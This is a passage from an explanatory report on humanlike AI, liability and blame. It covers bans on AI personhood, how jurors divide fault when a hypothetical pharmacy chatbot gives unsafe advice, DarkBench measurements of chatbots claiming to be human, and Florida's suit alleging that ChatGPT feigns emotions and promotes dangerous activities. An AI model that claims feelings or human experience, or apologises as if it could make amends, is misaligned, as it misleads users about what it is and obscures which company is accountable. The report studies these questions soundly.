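#### Denying AI legal personhood

Some American states have ruled out treating an AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, proposed in 2025, would have imposed a similar ban and declared AI systems nonsentient.

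These laws mainly affect the future, since courts did not recognise AI systems as persons anyway. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Supporters hoped this would help victims when no human was clearly at fault. But if a company could give Clara legal personhood and very little money, a court might order Clara to pay damages that the customer could never collect.

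A ban on AI personhood prevents courts from holding the AI itself liable, but it does not determine which company should pay. It also does not stop a juror from thinking that Clara is to blame.

### Dividing 100 percent when the AI is not a party

Like a fixed-sum scale, a jury's verdict form requires jurors to divide 100 percent of the fault, but it has no line for the AI. A hypothetical case, inferred from the rules on comparative fault, shows the effect. Suppose jurors privately think that the developer is 40 percent at fault for the customer's injury, Clara 30 percent, the pharmacy chain 20 percent and the customer 10 percent. The customer's losses are $100,000, and each company pays only its own share. Because Clara cannot appear on the form, the jurors have to put its 30 percent elsewhere.

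| What happens to Clara's 30 percent | Developer | Pharmacy chain | Customer | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes to the developer | 70% | 20% | 10% | $90,000 |
| The others take it in proportion | 57% | 29% | 14% | About $86,000 |
| It goes to the customer, for trusting Clara | 40% | 20% | 40% | $60,000 |
| Jurors decide that neither company was negligent | None | None | Not relevant | $0 |

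In the first two rows, blaming Clara costs the companies money. In the third, the customer receives exactly what she would if Clara were on the form and could not pay. The last row is the worst for the customer because jurors have to find a company negligent before they divide fault, and they may not do so if Clara's part in the accident makes it seem like bad luck.

Which row is most likely depends on why the jurors blame Clara. A juror who sees Clara as the developer's product would probably choose the first row. That fits Lima and colleagues' finding that people who pointed to an AI's own part in a decision also blamed its developer slightly more. A juror who sees Clara as an independent adviser might feel that no company did anything wrong.

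Mock-jury research has not yet settled the question. Nguyen and colleagues let mock jurors assign fault to the AI but did not compare a humanlike AI with a plain version of the same system. A better test would give half the participants the humanlike Clara and half a plain text service. Within each group, half would get a form that lets them assign fault to the AI and half a form that does not. Comparing the forms would show who is assigned the AI's share of fault when the AI is left off, and comparing the versions of Clara would show whether humanlike design changes the award.

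### Where public blame can still affect what a company pays

Few civil cases reach a jury, but predictions about what a jury would do influence settlements in the others. If both sides think the customer has a 60 percent chance of winning $100,000, they might settle for about $60,000 before costs. If her lawyer fears that jurors will see Clara as the culprit and lowers the estimate to 50 percent, the expected value of her claim falls by $10,000. The lawyer might instead expect jurors to be furious that a company had software speak like a caring nurse, and either belief could change the settlement amount even if it were false.

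Wording may also affect how much money people think someone owes, as it did in Fausey and Boroditsky's candle story, and lawyers choose their verbs carefully. A defence lawyer in California cannot argue that Clara autonomously caused the injury, but can probably still say "Clara told her it was safe" when describing what happened.

Blaming the AI may have its greatest effect before anyone hires a lawyer. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that turn an injury into a legal dispute. People recognise that something has harmed them, blame someone else for it, and then demand a remedy from that person or organisation. Someone who blames only the chatbot has nobody to demand a remedy from.

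People are most likely to drop a claim when the loss is small. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a refund without a lawyer and was awarded about $800. Many customers would have blamed the chatbot and given up. If humanlike design makes minor errors seem normal, as Brendel and colleagues found, a company could avoid many small claims that it would lose. Court records don't show how often this happens, because they include only the disputes that people pursued.

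After a death, families and their lawyers have much stronger reasons to examine the people and companies behind the chatbot. Garcia named the developer, its founders and Google as defendants. In September 2025, Garcia also testified to a US Senate committee, criticising design features such as a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

Complaints like these can lead to new laws as well as payments. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote AB 316, as saying that "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". Krell describes the AI as causing the harm, but her law is meant to stop companies from using that claim as an excuse.

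## Whether humanlike design that deflects blame is deceptive

California's AB 316 limits what a company can argue in court, but most customers decide whom to blame long before a case gets there. A company could give its AI a humanlike manner that leads customers to blame the AI. Whether this is deceptive depends on what customers come to believe, what the company gains, what customers lose and, on some accounts, what the company intended.

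Definitions of deception differ most over intent. American consumer protection law generally asks whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable customers, so a company can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. In everyday speech, deceiving people usually means doing it on purpose. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines dark patterns, another name for deceptive design, as practices that implicitly manipulate users' behaviour against their intentions, often for profit. This definition could cover a design that steers customers away from complaining, even if they believe nothing false.

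### The conditions for deception

Clara's customer could falsely believe that Clara is a human pharmacist, that Clara is a machine that really cares about her, or that Clara made a decision neither company could have prevented. Only the last belief gives her a reason to excuse the companies. Mistaking Clara for a human pharmacist would, if anything, draw her attention to the pharmacy chain as Clara's employer.

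Few people seem to believe strongly that machines care. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked American adults without specialist knowledge to rate the mental capacities of language models from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.60 for cognitive capacities and 1.75 for emotional ones.

The belief about prevention also has to be false for the design to be deceptive. If no reasonable developer could have foreseen Clara's error, a customer who excuses the developer isn't mistaken. Other customers may never think about the companies at all, which is a lapse of attention rather than a false belief.

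Deflecting blame could benefit a company by reducing complaints, refunds and lost customers. The evidence that humanlike design lowers a company's blame is mixed, and Crolic and colleagues found that it made angry customers think worse of the company. The evidence that it increases trust, as Mello and colleagues found, is better. A design could therefore be deceptive because it wins trust the system doesn't deserve, even if it deflects no blame.

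A customer who blames only Clara may never seek compensation or report the error, so the next caller could get the same advice. If the customer would never have complained anyway, the design has done her little harm.

### Design chosen to deflect blame and design that does so by accident

Suppose the pharmacy chain gave Clara a voice because some customers struggled with text menus. If those customers then blame Clara for its errors, the chain benefits from a side effect it did not plan. The chain's intent would be much clearer if it had tested several voices and chosen the one that led to the fewest complaints against it. If a chain chose the voice for convenience but kept it after discovering that it reduced complaints, the original motive would be a poor defence.

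Some humanlike cues are more clearly deliberate than others. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, explains that an AI's name, voice and appearance are planned. Someone must have chosen the name "Clara", for example. Other cues, perhaps including "I'd be comfortable with that", can be by-products of training, because language models learn from text in which people describe their own feelings and experiences.

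An internal memo, or a product test that compared versions by how much customers blamed the company, would be strong evidence that a company chose a design to deflect blame. The research on blame includes no such evidence, and lawsuits over humanlike chatbots have emphasised other motives. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's humanlike manner earns users' trust and prolongs their conversations. According to the complaint, this gives OpenAI more training data and leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions.

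Despite the lack of evidence, some companies may have made products humanlike in order to deflect blame, since companies rarely publish their reasons for design choices. Organisations sometimes blame software after a failure, as Stanford's leaders did, but that is a choice about what to say rather than how to design a product.

Florida's allegations also show how hard intent is to prove. In its complaint, Florida says ChatGPT uses emotional language because it predicts how a human would respond, which sounds like a by-product of training. Florida then calls the humanlike manner "purposeful". Both could be true if OpenAI noticed this behavior and kept it because it was profitable, but Florida would need evidence about OpenAI's decisions to show this.

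### Dishonest anthropomorphism

*Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) examines dishonest anthropomorphism, in which a machine's humanlike features exploit people's ordinary responses to one another and mislead them about the machine. A typical example is a robot that closes its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. People who assume the robot cannot see them may stop guarding their privacy.

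A critic can use this idea to object to one cue without rejecting all humanlike design. The robot's eyes would be honest if closing them turned off every camera. Clara's voice honestly signals that customers can speak to it, but it would be false for Clara to claim to have taken the cold remedy.

Apologies are the cue most closely connected to blame. When people apologise, listeners usually assume they had some part in the harm and can help put it right. Clara cannot pay compensation or order better testing, so an apology in its name could leave a customer thinking someone has dealt with the problem, much as Grok's apology made it look as though xAI had responded.

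#### How DarkBench scores humanlike claims

DarkBench tests what chatbots claim about themselves. Kran and colleagues wrote prompts meant to provoke six dark patterns, then used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three language models judged the responses. A response counted as anthropomorphic if it indicated that the chatbot was a person or anything else other than a chatbot. Such a response could mislead users about the chatbot's capacity for emotion.

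On average, the models did this in 35 percent of the relevant conversations, but the rates varied enormously:

| Model | Anthropomorphic responses |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 33% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current chatbots. The prompts were also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary conversations were probably lower. The judges came from the same model families as some of the tested chatbots, and Kran and colleagues found signs that the Gemini judge rated Gemini models leniently in another category, brand bias.

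The differences between models are more informative than the average. If one model almost never makes humanlike claims and another usually does, training on human writing does not make such claims unavoidable. A developer that knows its chatbot often claims to be a person therefore has a weak excuse for not fixing the problem.

The score covers only some humanlike behaviour. DarkBench has a separate category for attempts to befriend users, which can include answering as if the chatbot were human. The average in that category was 77 percent. The benchmark tests text, so it would not assess Clara's voice. It records what chatbots claim, but not what users believe or whom they blame.

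### The defence of humanlike design

Humanlike design can make a system easier and more pleasant to use. Ferrario and colleagues describe arguments that it can increase engagement, include people who find formal interfaces intimidating, and support users' autonomy and well-being. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that humanlike cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust and rapport. Akbulut and colleagues write that the effects of humanlike AI are often benign, and note that voice assistants help people whose hands or eyes are busy.

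Kran and colleagues accept much of this. They cite research in which humanlike chatbots reduced loneliness, and they call anthropomorphism a dark pattern only when companies use it irresponsibly. But Ferrario and colleagues point out that companies can profit from the extra engagement while users and institutions bear the harm.

These benefits justify some cues better than others. A voice helps a customer with poor eyesight, but Clara does not need to say it worries about her. A company that defends its whole design as easier to use should be able to explain what each humanlike feature contributes.

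Defenders can also argue that nobody is deceived if everyone knows they are talking to a machine. Freire and colleagues reply that people may still respond as though the machine had a humanlike mind. They call this "linguistic pareidolia" and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. But people can respond this way without holding a false belief, as when someone thanks a voice assistant out of habit.

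The Florida Attorney General makes the stronger objection that users who know ChatGPT is a machine may still think it is aware. Telling them they are talking to an AI would not correct this belief, nor would it tell Clara's customer which company tested the system or where to complain.

### Evidence on messages and wording

Companies could try to correct false beliefs by describing their products as machines. To test the effect of such messages, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. The videos presented language models in different ways:

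- as machines, by explaining how they generate text;
- as tools, by describing the tasks they suit;
- as companions, by describing them as potential social partners with intentions.

Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings of both cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62). But the machine and tool videos did not change how much mind people saw in the models. A company might therefore lower these ratings more by not advertising a chatbot as a companion than by adding a reminder that it is a machine.

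People who watched the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77). The humanlike language that Mello and colleagues tested increased trust, but their participants talked with a chatbot rather than watching a video about chatbots.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions after reading answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One said both that people could dive at a sunken city and that diving there was banned. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 percent of the time. The videos made no significant difference overall, but people who had watched the machine video relied less on the inconsistent answers.

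The companion video again increased perceived mind. Among those who watched it, people who had already answered the questions with Theta's help saw less cognitive ability in language models than people who had not yet done so. Experience with a fallible system may therefore weaken the effect of companion advertising. Each person watched only one video, so the study did not measure the effect of seeing such messages repeatedly.

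Less humanlike wording has also had little effect on trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two online health services. One description in each pair used humanlike language, such as verbs that portrayed the product as thinking or communicating, and the other avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the humanlike description, although the results varied by product type. Because people only chose between products, the experiment didn't measure how much they trusted either one.

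Neither Chen and colleagues nor Inie and colleagues measured blame. Petersen and Almor asked about responsibility, but their change of wording did not clearly change the company's average rating. A notice that a system is an AI might have even less effect, because people in most of the experiments on blame already knew they were judging a machine.

### Rules on humanlike AI

Most of the rules require companies to make clear that a chatbot is not human, or are meant to protect users who become dependent on one.

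Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Clara could comply by introducing itself as an AI assistant and still keep its name, warm voice and use of "I".

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must disclose that it is not. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue the operator. The law excludes bots used only for customer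 service, so it probably would not cover Clara.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and not make replacing human contact a design goal. These provisions address the risk that users will mistake an AI for a person or become dependent on it, but not who gets blamed for harm.

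#### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, under the state's consumer protection law and public nuisance law. Among other things, the state objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person pronouns, imitation of emotion and description of itself as a friend. It also argues that the memory feature, which draws on past conversations, simulates a personal connection. The unfair practices listed in the complaint include offering a product that "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to earn users' trust and engagement.

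This objection goes further than Article 50 because it applies to false signs of emotion even when users know that ChatGPT is a machine. The harms at issue are misplaced trust and excessive use, not deflected blame.

The complaint blames both ChatGPT and the company. It alleges that ChatGPT "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities", which presents ChatGPT as the one acting, but it still asks the court to hold OpenAI and Altman responsible. Florida's lawyers evidently did not think this wording would let the company escape responsibility.

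No court had ruled on these allegations when a federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Florida asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*).

| Rule or case | Main concern | Does it address blame? |
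|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mistaken identity | No |
| California's SB 243 | Mistaken identity, dependence and self-harm | Only indirectly, by letting injured people sue the operator |
| China's draft rules | Mistaken identity and dependence | Not directly |
| Florida's lawsuit, on humanlike features | False signs of emotion, misplaced trust and excessive use | It blames OpenAI but does not focus on deflected blame |
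| California's AB 316 | The defence that an AI acted autonomously | Yes, but only in court |

### Design options

A company that wants to keep a humanlike assistant could still make its own role clear. After Clara's mistake, the pharmacy chain could write to the customer in its own name, explaining what went wrong, identifying the developer and describing how to claim compensation. Clara could also offer to connect callers with a human complaints team whenever they report an error or an injury.

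| Option | Evidence so far | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise in the company's name | No direct comparison with an apology in the AI's name | Untested |
| Name the developer and deployer after an error, with a route for complaints | None | Untested |
| Stop the chatbot claiming feelings or human experiences | DarkBench can help check whether it still does | Untested |
| Avoid advertising the chatbot as a companion | Chen and colleagues found that companion messages increase perceived mind | Untested |
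| Describe the chatbot as a machine | Chen and colleagues found less reliance on inconsistent answers, but no fall in perceived mind | Untested |
| Use less humanlike descriptions | Inie and colleagues found no overall effect on trust | Petersen and Almor found no clear change for the company |

Kim and Song found that humanlike agents regain more trust by blaming themselves, so some companies may resist apologising in their own name. A regulator could require the company to sign any apology for a serious error.

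To test a complaints route, researchers should record how many people use it and which company they name, and also ask whom they blame. A customer may say that Clara was entirely at fault and still want a refund from the pharmacy chain. The customer needs to know where to ask for it, whether or not Clara's voice has changed her opinion of the company.
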